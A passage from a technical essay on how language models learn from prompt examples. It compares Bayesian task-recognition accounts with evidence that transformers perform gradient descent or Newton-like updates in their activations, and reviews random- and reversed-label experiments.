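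p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

A made-up case shows how this can look like learning. Suppose that a task has a prior probability of 0.01, and that each example in the prompt is ten times likelier under this task than under the alternatives. The odds start at 1 to 99 and grow tenfold with each example, so after n examples the task's probability is:

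10ⁿ / (10ⁿ + 99)

Suppose also that the correct answer to the final question has a probability of 0.9 if this is the task and 0.1 otherwise.

| Examples in the prompt | Probability of the task | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

The model could do the task all along, with a success rate of 0.9, and the examples only raised the probability it assigned to the correct task. The last column nevertheless looks like the learning curve of a system picking up a new skill.

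The same arithmetic makes Shah's puzzle sharper. If an ideal Bayesian needed 50 examples to raise the probability of the right task from 0.01 to 0.91, each example would be only about 1.15 times likelier under that task than under the alternatives. A correct sum of two-digit numbers should be far stronger evidence of addition. GPT-3 might also have been using the examples to infer other things, such as the format of the answers or that the author gets sums right. If not, it was either a poor approximation of an ideal Bayesian or was getting something else from the examples besides the identity of the task.

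### What the proof assumes, and a synthetic test

In the theory of Xie and colleagues, each training document comes from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between hidden states with fixed probabilities and produces a token in each state. The document's concept sets those probabilities. The theory assumes that the language model has learned the training distribution exactly and that the concept behind the prompt is one of those in the training data. It also assumes that this concept allows every transition between hidden states, however improbable, so that no prompt is impossible under it.

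The difficulty is that a few-shot prompt is strange text. Biographies do not normally jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi," so the joins between examples can mislead the model about the concept. Xie and colleagues proved that the model still ends up with the best possible predictions, as the number of examples grows, if for every rival concept θ:

Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

Here θ* is the true concept. The left side sums, over the tokens of one example, the average amount by which each token's log-probability is higher under the true concept than under the rival. The right side is a bound on the misleading effect of the joins. In the made-up case above, each example would provide log 10, or about 2.3, of evidence, so the theorem would apply if the bound were lower than that. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence per join. The evidence comes from the questions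 as well as the answers, since a list of famous names suggests biographies.

To test the theory, Xie and colleagues generated an artificial language with five concepts and trained small networks on 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. Transformers trained on a single concept or on random transitions did not improve with examples. This showed that it was important for the training data to contain a mixture of concepts for the model to tell apart.

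They also wrote prompts from five new concepts that were absent from the training data, and in-context learning failed. This failure is the paper's most direct evidence that the networks were selecting among concepts learned in training. Nobody could run the same test on GPT-3, because it is too hard to establish that a task is missing from the web. However, the network in this test had only four layers, and training on only five concepts puts little pressure on a network to learn anything more general. The result shows that in-context learning can consist entirely of recognition, but not whether it still does when the training tasks number in the thousands.

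Some of the networks' quirks resemble GPT-3's. In some settings they did worse with a few examples than with none and recovered with more, as GPT-3 did on LAMBADA. Xie and colleagues suggest that the prompt's odd structure is distracting at first. Reordering four examples could also change accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. An ideal Bayesian who treated the examples as independent would multiply the same likelihoods in any order and get the same answer. Reordering does change the joins between examples, so the theory allows some sensitivity to order, but a difference of 40 points suggests that the networks were approximating Bayesian inference rather badly.

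The effect of model size is also hard to explain on this account. With 64 examples in the prompt, a 12-layer transformer got 81% right and a 16-layer one 85%, although they had the same loss on held-out text from the training distribution. If both had matched that distribution exactly, as the theory assumes, they would have made the same predictions. LSTMs, an older recurrent design, reached 96% with fewer parameters. Xie and colleagues left these differences as open questions.

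### Locating a task without examples

If examples only identify a task, a good description of the task should work just as well. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) tested this on French-to-English translation in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*. They argued that the examples mainly serve for "task location" among the tasks GPT-3 has already learned, and that the model often isn't learning the task from them. Other researchers call this task recognition.

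They compared OpenAI's prompt format with two of their own. One put "French:" before the source sentence and "English:" after it. In the other, they wrote that a "masterful French translator" would translate the phrase flawlessly. The table shows BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, for a GPT-3 model they believed had 13 billion parameters.

| Prompt | No examples | 1 example | 10 examples |
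|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| Language names and colons | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 |
| Masterful translator | 32.9 | not tested | not tested |

With OpenAI's format, the model seems to learn from examples, since they raise its score by nine points. With the colon format, it does as well without examples as with ten. The low score without examples in OpenAI's format therefore reflects a prompt that made the task unclear, and most of the apparent learning disappears with a better prompt. A single example lowered the score for the colon format. Reynolds and McDonell read the output and found that the model was treating the example as part of a continuing story and carrying its meaning into the next translation.

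The result is less clear than the table suggests. OpenAI had reported 38.3 for its 13-billion-parameter model with 64 examples, which is higher than any score in the table. Reynolds and McDonell could not repeat that test, and their scores for OpenAI's format were generally lower than the published ones. On a smaller model, the colon prompt scored 23.5 without examples, slightly below the 25.1 that OpenAI's format scored with ten. Translation is also the easiest case for Reynolds and McDonell's view, because Brown and colleagues had already said that GPT-3 must have learned to translate in training. We therefore cannot tell from the experiment whether the same is true of tasks with invented words or scrambled letters.

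Their advice on writing prompts fits the Bayesian formula well. They describe GPT-3's output as a distribution over the ways any person might continue the text, so an ambiguous prompt can lead to continuations that seem to come from different people. They say a good prompt is inconsistent with the continuations the user doesn't want, which in Bayesian terms means it should be improbable under the wrong tasks. Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter's *Newsletter #152* similarly describes prompting as designing an input whose most likely continuation involves performing the task.

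A commenter on Scholl's post also thought that GPT-3 was mostly locating tasks, but warned that a system that only does this could still surprise us if we misjudge how widely its existing abilities apply.

### The same predictions from different algorithms

This view describes what a network computes and leaves open how. Ortega and colleagues write that meta-trained systems behave "as if" they had a probabilistic model, without explicitly calculating Bayesian updates. Xie and colleagues describe learning as a result of Bayesian inference "without an explicit inference algorithm." A transformer that matched the Bayesian formula perfectly might be using any of several procedures, some of which might deserve to be called learning algorithms or even optimizers.

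The contrast between recognizing a task and learning one also depends on which tasks the prior includes. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) points out that the hidden variable in the formula can be a style of writing or the matrix of weights in a linear regression problem. If the prior covers every possible matrix, then identifying the task means estimating the matrix from the examples, which statisticians call fitting a model. This is technically recognition, but the network could still handle rules it had never encountered in training. The claim that GPT-3 was only recognizing tasks therefore also requires its prior to have been concentrated on tasks from its training data. Experiments that shuffle the labels in prompts or vary the number of training tasks give more direct evidence about this than the Bayesian formula does.

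The coin shows how little the predictions reveal about the algorithm. A network could count heads and tails and compute (heads + 1)/(n + 2). It could also keep a long list of possible biases, score each one against the tosses so far, and average their predictions by score, which comes closer to the 2019 definition of an optimizer because it scores a set of candidates. Or it could store only its current estimate m and correct it after each toss x, where x is 1 for heads and 0 for tails:

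m ← m + (x − m)/(n + 3)

Here n is the number of tosses before x. This update gives exactly the same estimates as the counts. It is also a step of gradient descent on the squared error ½(x − m)², with a step size of 1/(n + 3), and it takes place entirely in the activations. So a network can be a perfect Bayesian predictor while running gradient descent, and nobody could tell from its predictions alone whether it was doing so.

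## The view that transformers run gradient descent while reading a prompt

In late 2022, two groups of researchers argued that transformers do something similar to gradient descent in their activations when they process a list of solved examples. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) made the simpler version of the argument in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. They showed that one attention layer with suitable weights changes its prediction exactly as a step of gradient descent would, and that training can find those weights.

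This claim goes further than the Bayesian account because it specifies the algorithm as well as the predictions. Von Oswald and colleagues wrote that trained transformers "become mesa-optimizers," meaning that they fit a model to the prompt by gradient descent during the forward pass. Whether that counts as search in the 2019 sense is a separate question. They also hypothesized that language models learn from prompts through similar mechanisms, and Dai and colleagues claimed this of GPT models at about the same time. But von Oswald's team experimented on small networks trained on regression problems, where the mathematics is simple enough to check.

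### One gradient step as an attention layer

A linear model predicts y as Wx, where x is a list of input numbers and W is a matrix of weights. Given N solved examples, its squared error is:

L(W) = (1/2N) Σᵢ ‖W xᵢ − yᵢ‖²

One step of gradient descent with step size η changes W by:

ΔW = −(η/N) Σᵢ (W xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀ

Here xᵢᵀ is the input xᵢ written as a row, so that each product has the same shape as W. To see what the step does to the prediction for a new input x_q, we multiply the new weights by x_q:

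(W + ΔW) x_q = W x_q + (η/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − W xᵢ)(xᵢ · x_q)

The dot product xᵢ · x_q measures how far the example's input points in the same direction as the query. So the gradient step adds up the model's errors on the examples, weighting each error by how similar that example is to the query. A system that can compute this sum gets the benefit of the step without storing the new W.

Attention layers compute sums of this form. From each token's activations the layer computes three lists of numbers, a key, a query and a value. To update a token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token, and uses the results as weights in a sum of the values. A standard transformer first applies the softmax function, which turns the dot products into positive weights that add up to 1. Von Oswald and colleagues left the softmax out, which gives linear self-attention:

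eⱼ ← eⱼ + P Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ · qⱼ)

Here eⱼ stands for the activations of token j. The layer multiplies these activations by the matrices W_K, W_Q and W_V to get the token's key, query and value, and P is a final projection matrix. All four matrices are ordinary weights.

Each token in the construction contains the input and label of one example, so e = (x, y). The table gives the matrices in blocks, with semicolons between rows. I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged, and W₀ is the linear model's starting value.

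| Matrix | Blocks | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Key, W_K | [I 0; 0 0] | keeps x and drops y |
| Query, W_Q | [I 0; 0 0] | keeps x and drops y |
| Value, W_V | [0 0; W₀ −I] | produces the starting model's error, W₀x − y |
| Projection, P | (η/N) I | multiplies the sum by the step size |

With these weights, the layer leaves every x unchanged and changes every y to y − ΔWx. The errors are then the same as if a gradient step had added ΔW to W and left the labels unchanged. The query token has no label, so its y entry starts at −W₀x_q. The layer changes this to −(W₀ + ΔW)x_q, and multiplying by −1 gives the prediction. In the experiments W₀ was zero, so the entry started at zero.

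### The same calculation with numbers

Suppose the prompt contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), and asks for the label of 3. The rule is y = 2x, so the answer is 6. We start from W = 0 and take one gradient step with η = 0.4. Since N = 2, η/N is 0.2:

W = 0.2 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 2

The prediction is then 2 × 3 = 6. The attention layer multiplies each example's input by the query, which gives 3 and 6, and uses these numbers as weights for the labels:

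0.2 × (2×3 + 4×6) = 6

The answer is the same, although the number 2 never appears as a weight anywhere in the layer's calculation.

One step was enough here only because the step size happened to suit the examples. With η = 0.2, the prediction approaches 6 over several layers:

| Layer | Labels entering the layer | Added to the prediction | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 4 | 0.1 × (2×3 + 4×6) = 3 | 3 |
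| 2 | 1 and 2 | 0.1 × (1×3 + 2×6) = 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.1 × (0.5×3 + 1×6) = 0.75 | 5.25 |

Ordinary gradient descent would take W through 1, 1.5 and 1.75 and make the same three predictions. A stack of K such layers can therefore carry out K steps.

The step size is part of the matrix P, so it is fixed before the layer reads the prompt and can be too large for some prompts. Suppose the examples were (2, 4) and (4, 8), which follow the same rule with larger inputs. With η = 0.2, the first layer would predict 12, twice the right answer, and the second would return the prediction to 0. A network that works this way should do well on prompts like those in its training but badly on prompts with much larger inputs.

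The construction proves that a transformer with certain weights performs gradient descent. Training might produce quite different weights, so several groups trained small transformers to check.

### Transformers that learn new functions

In the first of these experiments, *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Garg, Tsipras and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on functions alone, with no text, because it is hard to establish whether a task was in GPT-3's training data. They were not looking for gradient descent in particular. Their main network used GPT-2's design, with 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters. For each training prompt, they drew 20 random weights and a series of random inputs of 20 numbers each, then labelled each input with the weighted sum of its numbers. The network had to predict each label from the input-label pairs before it. They trained it on 32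 million functions, then tested it on new ones.

They compared the network with least squares, the standard method of choosing the weights with the smallest squared error on the examples. With fewer than 20 examples, the network did about as well as least squares. Twenty examples without noise determine the 20 weights, so least squares makes no error from then on. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, the network's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40.

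Memorized functions cannot explain this. Garg and colleagues calculated that choosing the best of the 32 million sets of weights used in training would give an error of about 0.2, hundreds of times higher than the network's actual error. When they trained a network on only 10,000 different functions, it still came close to the original network's error, although the best stored function would have given an error of about 0.5. Garg's original network could therefore estimate functions that were not in its training data, at least within the one family it was trained on, whereas the networks that Xie and colleagues trained on five concepts had failed on new ones.

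*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) points out that least squares also takes a set of examples and returns predictions, so it would qualify as an in-context learner. The transformer is unusual because optimization over many prompts produced its procedure.

Garg and colleagues also changed the prompts to test how general that procedure was. When all the example inputs had the same pattern of plus and minus signs and the query had a different one, the error after 40 examples was only 0.004. A network that copied the labels of similar examples would have done much worse. But the error rose to 0.58 when they multiplied the inputs by three, and was 0.30 when they divided them by three. Rescaling does not affect least squares. Gradient descent with a fixed step size would fail in this way, though many other approximations would also break down outside the range they were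 trained on.

Garg and colleagues also trained separate transformers on nonlinear functions. For small decision trees, which give an answer after a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, the transformer's error was 0.12 after 100 examples. XGBoost, a widely used program for learning trees, had an error of 0.62, or 0.31 when given only the signs of the inputs, which were all the trees used. A gradient step on a linear model could not fit such a tree unless other layers first supplied suitable features. For functions computed by two-layer neural networks, the transformer's error of 0.17 equaled that of a network of the same kind trained on the same 100 examples with Adam, a variant of gradient descent. Equal accuracy does not mean that the transformer was running Adam, and Garg and colleagues did not claim that it was.

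### Matching predictions to textbook methods

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, tried to identify the algorithm. They first proved that a transformer can implement several learning algorithms. One layer can copy numbers between tokens, multiply them, divide them, or add them with fixed coefficients, and a short chain of such layers can carry out either a step of gradient descent or an update of ridge regression.

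Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty on large weights. If the rows of the matrix X are the example inputs, y is the list of labels and S stands for XᵀX, the ridge solution is:

w = (S + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and λ = 0 gives ordinary least squares.

They trained transformers on linear functions with eight inputs and compared the predictions with those of several learning methods. For almost any number of examples, the squared difference between the predictions of their best network, which had 16 layers, and those of least squares was below 0.01. A single gradient step, one pass of gradient descent through the examples, and nearest-neighbor methods all matched the network less closely.

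When the labels are noisy, the best possible predictor is ridge regression with λ equal to the noise variance divided by the variance of the true weights. A noisy label is weaker evidence, so the predictor should stay closer to its prior. As Akyürek and colleagues increased the noise, the λ that best fitted the network rose, and it matched the Bayes-optimal value at every noise level. We would expect this of a well-trained network, given Ortega and colleagues' proof.

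Networks with one layer came closest to a single step of gradient descent, though the fit was poor. Those with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares. Ridge regression is not the ideal method for this data, which had no noise, so the shallower networks were using it, or something like it, because of their limited capacity. Shortening the activation lists had a similar effect.

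Each label is the method that came closest among the few compared, and different methods can give the same answer. In the example with (1, 2) and (2, 4), a gradient step with η = 0.2 gives W = 1, and so does ridge regression with λ = 5, since 10/(5 + 5) = 1. With the inputs doubled and the rule unchanged, the gradient step gives 4 and ridge regression gives 1.6, so testing a wide enough range of prompts can distinguish the two. It is harder to tell what a deep network is doing when it matches least squares. Gradient descent that starts from zero reaches the least-squares answer if it runs long enough, even when there are too few examples to determine the weights. The deep networks could therefore have reached that answer by many small steps or by a more direct calculation.

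Akyürek and colleagues therefore looked at the activations as well. They froze a trained network and used probes, small networks trained to predict a particular quantity from another network's activations. On problems with four inputs, a probe could recover Xᵀy, the sum of each input times its label, starting at about layer 7, and the least-squares weights starting at about layer 12. Probes did significantly worse on a control network whose training problems all used the same weights, so it had nothing to learn from the prompt.

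The order makes sense, since one would normally compute Xᵀy before the weights. But both the first gradient step from zero and the ridge formula use Xᵀy, so finding it does not favor either method. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, and the network may not use it. The probes had to be nonlinear to work well, so the trained network stored these quantities in a different form from the one in the proofs.

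### Comparing the weights themselves

Von Oswald and colleagues had stronger evidence because their simplest network, a single layer of linear self-attention, was small enough to compare with the construction weight by weight. They trained it on new problems at every step, each with ten inputs, one output and ten solved examples. They compared it with a layer that had the constructed weights and the step size that worked best on 10,000 problems.

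They then compared the two layers on another 10,000 problems. They measured the difference between the layers' predictions, and also how each layer's prediction changed as the query changed, which reveals the linear model that the layer has in effect fitted to the prompt. They compared these fitted models by distance and by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. After training, the two layers agreed almost perfectly on every measure.

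Two different algorithms could still agree on typical problems, so the researchers made further checks. The trained matrices had the same pattern as the constructed ones, apart from a scale factor that can move from one matrix to another without affecting the output. When the researchers corrected for this factor and averaged the trained and constructed weights, the resulting layer did as well as either original. The trained and constructed layers also got worse at the same rate as the inputs grew beyond the training range. When the researchers applied each layer repeatedly, with its update reduced to three quarters of its size, both kept lowering the error for 50 steps.

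A layer matched gradient descent almost perfectly when it was trained on several thousand different problems, but not when it was trained on a fixed set of 128.

I find it hard to interpret these results as anything other than this layer performing gradient descent. But a single linear layer can do very little else. It can only add up values weighted by dot products of keys and queries, and Mahankali and colleagues later proved that a gradient step is optimal for such a layer. Training found the best procedure available to a very limited network. A larger network can implement more procedures, and we cannot assume that training would produce the same one.

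### Adding the parts of a standard transformer

GPT-3 uses softmax attention, which fits the construction less well. In the example with (1, 2) and (2, 4), the dot products for the query 3 are 3 and 6. The softmax turns them into weights of about 0.05 and 0.95, so the layer outputs a weighted average of the labels, 3.9. For the query −3, the weights are reversed and the average is 2.1. The correct answers are 6 and −6, and no fixed multiplier can produce both from these averages.

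A second attention head, which runs in parallel with its own weights, can fix most of this. If its dot products have the opposite sign, it produces 2.1 for the query 3 and 3.9 for the query −3. Subtracting its output from the first head's gives 1.8 and −1.8, which have the right signs and equal sizes. The difference is nearly proportional to the query when the dot products are small, and flattens out when they are large.

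Von Oswald and colleagues found this cancellation in the weights of a trained layer with two softmax heads. One head could not match a gradient step. Two came much closer, in accuracy and in agreement with the construction, but still had difficulty reaching the accuracy of gradient descent. Adding layer normalization, which rescales the activations in standard transformers, also lowered accuracy and agreement.

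The construction also assumes that each token contains both an input and its label. In a few-shot prompt they are separate, so a network would first have to combine them. A two-layer network trained on separate tokens reached the accuracy of one gradient step, not two, and took about ten times as long to train. Shortly before the network's error dropped, the first layer's output for each token became sensitive to the next token. This suggests that the first layer was copying each label to its input's position and the second was taking the gradient step. The copying worked only with softmax in the first layer. GPT-3 cannot attend to later tokens, so it would have to copy each input forward to its label instead.

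Few of the tasks people give a language model are linear functions, and von Oswald and colleagues thought it unreasonable to explain large transformers by gradient descent on linear models alone. They proposed that other parts of the network can first turn x into more useful features m(x), so that the attention layer fits Wm(x), which can be a curve. They tested this on sine waves, with ten solved examples of each wave. The transformer's predictions closely resembled those of a network trained to produce good features for a single gradient step on its last layer.

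### Deeper networks and GD++

If each layer took one plain gradient step, a trained network with several layers would do as well as the same number of steps with the best step sizes. Von Oswald and colleagues found that trained networks did better. This was true of a network that applied one linear layer twice, and of a network with five separate layers. To explain the difference they introduced a modified algorithm, GD++, which also changes the inputs at every step:

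x ← x − γSx

Here S is XᵀX again, and γ is a small number. The construction needs only minor changes to do this in the same layer as the gradient step.

The change helps because gradient descent is slow when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. The step has to be small enough for the direction with the most variation, which makes progress slow in the others. Suppose the squared inputs add up to 10 along one direction and 1 along another. The transformation multiplies a total of s by (1 − γs)², so with γ = 0.05 the totals become 2.5 and about 0.9. Their ratio falls from 10 to less than 3, and larger steps become safe.

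GD++ used one value of η and one of γ to match the network that applied the same layer twice, and the averaged weights worked as they had for a single layer. To match the five-layer network, GD++ needed separate values for every layer, ten in all. Its predictions then matched the network's almost perfectly, but averaging the weights raised the error. A 12-layer network with four heads per layer and the usual feed-forward parts, but no layer normalization, also behaved much like GD++.

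The researchers tuned η and γ to solve the regression problems rather than to imitate the network, so the agreement counts as evidence. But they had introduced GD++ to explain a result that plain gradient descent could not. The evidence for the deeper networks is also limited to agreement in predictions, and lacks the match in weights that made the single-layer result so convincing.

Even a very small network can depart from plain gradient descent. In *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, Ott (2025) proved that a linear transformer with the same weights in every layer performs preconditioned gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by a fixed matrix before each step. With two layers and two-dimensional inputs, the best matrix only rescales the gradient when the context length is below 15. At 15 and above, it also rotates the gradient, so the step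 no longer follows the direction of steepest descent.

### Faster than gradient descent

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argued that full transformers learn a different kind of algorithm. Gradient descent is a first-order method, which uses only the slope of the error. A second-order method also uses its curvature, meaning how the slope changes from place to place. In linear regression S describes the curvature, and the solution is S⁻¹Xᵀy if S has an inverse. Iterative Newton, the method they mainly used for comparison, improves an estimate M of that inverse:

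M ← 2M − MSM, with w = MXᵀy

For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), S is 1² + 2² = 5 and Xᵀy is 10. If we start Newton's method from M = 0.1, its first prediction for the query 3 equals that of gradient descent with η = 0.2, which makes the two easy to compare:

| Estimate | Gradient descent | Iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 5.63 |
| 4 | 5.63 | 5.98 |
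| 5 | 5.81 | 6.00 |

In this example, the predictions in the Newton column match those of gradient descent after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps, so the number of gradient steps needed to match Newton's method doubles with each iteration. If a network's layers correspond to Newton iterations, the number of gradient steps needed to match them should grow exponentially from layer to layer.

Fu and colleagues tested this on a 12-layer softmax transformer trained like Garg and colleagues' network. They froze it and trained a new readout for each layer to see what the network would have predicted at that point. They then compared each layer's errors with those of each algorithm after different numbers of steps, and recorded the number of steps that gave the closest match.

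From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer corresponded to about three more iterations of Newton's method. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match each layer grew exponentially, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. A 12-layer transformer taking one gradient step per layer could not have done this. The contrast was even clearer when the inputs varied 100 times as much in half of the directions as in the other half. Gradient descent needed 2,000 steps on these problems, while the transformer was about as accurate as 21 Newton iterations, the same number as on ordinary problems.

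They also proved that a transformer can carry out k Newton iterations with k + 8 layers, although the proof uses a form of attention without softmax in which tokens can attend to later ones. They concluded that the trained network approximates some second-order method, but did not claim it was Newton's, because BFGS, another method that estimates curvature, matched the network's layer-by-layer progress just as well.

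The method a network learns seems to depend on what its design makes easy. On the same problems, the predictions of LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, did not improve from layer to layer as transformers' did. LSTMs also fitted recent examples better than early ones, much like a version of gradient descent that takes one step per example and then moves on. Fu and colleagues suggested that limited memory is the cause, since an LSTM cannot go back to earlier examples as a transformer can.

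I think these results rule out one plain gradient step per layer for this kind of transformer, but they are weaker evidence against the broader idea that the network improves a fitted model step by step. Von Oswald and colleagues had noticed that the input transformation in GD++ resembles the start of a series for computing an inverse, which Newton's method also approximates. Fu and colleagues added in a later footnote that, according to Vladymyrov and colleagues, a variant of gradient descent can imitate Iterative Newton and converge as fast. They counted this as support for their own view, but it could equally support a broad version of von Oswald and colleagues' claim. Part of the disagreement is therefore about which variants still count as gradient descent.

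### Proofs for classification

Most of the early proofs concerned linear regression, and later work extended them to classification, where the label is a category. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) found that on classification problems a linear attention layer takes a step of gradient descent, while a softmax layer takes a step of kernel gradient descent, in which examples closer to the query affect the prediction more. This lets the softmax layer fit nonlinear boundaries. It also adapts its step size to the prompt, which the linear layer cannot do. The softmax layer did better on a difficult artificial task, and both the kernel and the adaptive step size contributed.

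Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, proved an exact correspondence for softmax attention. Each label is +1 or −1, and a weight vector θ classifies an input x by the sign of θ · x. If z = yx, the product θ · z is positive when the answer is right, and the exponential loss Σᵢ exp(−θ · zᵢ) penalizes wrong answers heavily. Dividing the gradient of this loss by the loss itself gives a normalized step:

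θ ← θ + η Σᵢ zᵢ exp(−θ · zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−θ · zⱼ)

The fractions are softmax weights, so a softmax attention layer can compute this sum exactly. The examples that θ classifies worst get the most weight. Zhang and Cao proved that L layers can carry out exactly L such steps. If a straight boundary can separate the two classes, the result approaches the boundary with the widest margin as the number of layers grows.

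They also proved that training can find these weights, but GPT-3 was trained differently. They trained one layer to imitate a single step of gradient descent and then applied that layer repeatedly. The prompt had a reserved place for θ, and the network output θ itself instead of a label. The layer learned normalized steps even though it was trained to imitate ordinary ones. A network trained to copy gradient descent is weak evidence about what a network would learn if it were trained only to predict labels.

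A 2024 experiment by Anwar and colleagues, which Zhang and Cao mention in their review of earlier work, casts some doubt on the match between transformers and textbook algorithms. Anwar and colleagues altered prompts to cause large errors in transformers trained on linear regression. These attacks transferred poorly to classical learning algorithms and to transformers trained from a different random start. If all these systems ran the same algorithm, we would expect them to share its weaknesses. Two transformers can apparently agree on ordinary regression problems and still compute their answers in different ways.

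## Whether prompt examples teach a new task or identify a known one

Xie and colleagues' networks failed on concepts missing from their training data, while Garg and colleagues' networks fitted functions they had never encountered. Nobody can list all the tasks in a language model's training text, so researchers have mostly tested these models by changing the labels in the prompt, which are the answers given with the examples. If a model only recognizes tasks, the examples just have to look like the right task, and their labels need not be correct. The labels have to be informative for task learning, which means acquiring from the prompt an input-output rule that training did not supply.

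| Prompt | Task recognition alone | Task learning alone |
|---|---|---|
| Labels chosen at random | accuracy hardly changes | accuracy falls to chance |
| Every label reversed | the usual answers | the reversed answers |
| Meaningless labels, such as "foo" and "bar" | chance | near-normal accuracy, given enough examples |
| A rule absent from training | answers that fit a familiar rule | answers that approach the new rule |

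The gradient-descent interpretation belongs in the right-hand column. If the two labels are +1 and −1 and the fitted model starts at zero, its prediction for a query x_q after one gradient step is proportional to Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_q). Reversing every label therefore reverses the prediction, and when the labels are random, the terms of the sum tend to cancel out. The Bayesian interpretation fits either column, depending on which tasks have a reasonable prior probability.

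### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues ran the first large test of this kind in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022). They replaced each example's label with one drawn at random from the task's possible labels, so a positive film review might be marked "negative." They tested six language models, ranging in size from 774 million parameters to the original GPT-3, with 16 examples per prompt. The 26 datasets covered tasks such as judging sentiment, detecting hate speech and answering multiple-choice questions.

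Random labels lowered most models' scores by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average drop of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, kept 97% of the benefit of examples on multiple-choice tasks even when every label was wrong, but it lost nearly 10 points on classification.

Other features of the examples mattered more. When Min and colleagues replaced the example inputs with unrelated sentences, most of the models they tested lost 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model chose the most probable label for an input, but by at most 2 points under the "channel" method, which chooses the label that makes the input most probable. Prompts with only inputs or only labels were little better than no examples at all. The examples therefore helped by showing what kind of text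 to expect, what the possible answers were and how inputs and answers were laid out.

Min and colleagues concluded that, if learning means picking up the relation between inputs and labels, language models "do not learn new tasks at test time." They added that the models do learn under a broader definition, which includes adapting to the format and the kind of text. The first conclusion goes a little too far. Their results show that a model can do without the labels when it already knows the task, but it might still be able to use them on an unfamiliar one. They also tested GPT-3 on only six of the datasets because of their budget.

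### When correct labels matter

An average over many tasks can hide large differences between them. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) reports a reanalysis with 17 classification datasets, in which the researchers varied the percentage s of correct labels and fitted a straight line to the accuracy:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ s

In their own setup, the average slope β₁ was 0.309, so accuracy fell by about 0.3 points for each percentage point of labels they corrupted. By that estimate, corrupting half the labels would lower accuracy by about 15 points. The slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815. The highest value came from a hate-speech dataset where GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between all-correct and all-wrong labels. They saw similar cases with GPT-3.

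Much of the disagreement with Min and colleagues comes from how each group measured the effect. Min and colleagues obtained many of their results with the channel method, which makes models less sensitive to labels. In the reanalysis, slopes below 0.1 mostly came from tasks on which the model was barely better than guessing. Wrong labels can't lower accuracy much when it is already near chance, so part of the apparent insensitivity to labels was due to poor performance.

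Corrupting labels can also change how often each one appears, which may itself affect the answers. When the researchers balanced the labels on datasets where one class was much more common, the average slope was still 0.19 for GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, and 0.31 for GPT-J. The labels mattered less when the prompt described the task in more detail. We would expect this under task recognition, since a model that has been told the task needs less help from the examples.

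### Reversed labels

Random labels carry no consistent rule, so they cannot show whether a model would follow one. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues instead swapped the two labels in every example. They gave models 16 examples of each class on six two-class tasks and scored the answers against the original labels, so a model that followed the swapped labels would score below 50%.

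With reversed labels in the prompt examples, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a later model trained to follow instructions, fell from 90.3% to 22.5% accuracy. If it had reversed every answer, it would have scored 9.7%. Google's PaLM models, trained only to predict text, fell to as low as 31%, and smaller models mostly kept giving the usual answers. Even the largest of the original GPT-3 models, davinci, dropped only to about chance, so the reversed labels disrupted its usual answers but did not get it to adopt the new rule.

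Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to scale. PaLM is the best evidence for this, because its three versions had the same training data and differed only in size. OpenAI's models are harder to compare, since the company had not published the size of text-davinci-002 or how its training differed from GPT-3's. Training also matters. Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM fine-tuned on tasks phrased as instructions, never scored below chance with reversed labels.

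A model that follows reversed labels is doing more than recognizing an ordinary sentiment task, but *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) argues that adapting to reversed or unrelated labels is still consistent with Bayesian learning. For example, suppose a model assigns the reversed task a prior probability of one in a million, and assigns a 90% chance that each label fits whichever task is in use. Each reversed example is then nine times as likely under the reversed task as under the ordinary one. After seven such examples, the reversed task is nearly five times as probable as the ordinary one.

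Wei and colleagues' prompts contained 32 examples, so on these assumptions an ideal Bayesian would have switched to the reversed task long before the end. GPT-3 did not switch, perhaps because it gave the reversed task a smaller prior probability than assumed, treated the labels as noise, or approximated Bayesian inference poorly.

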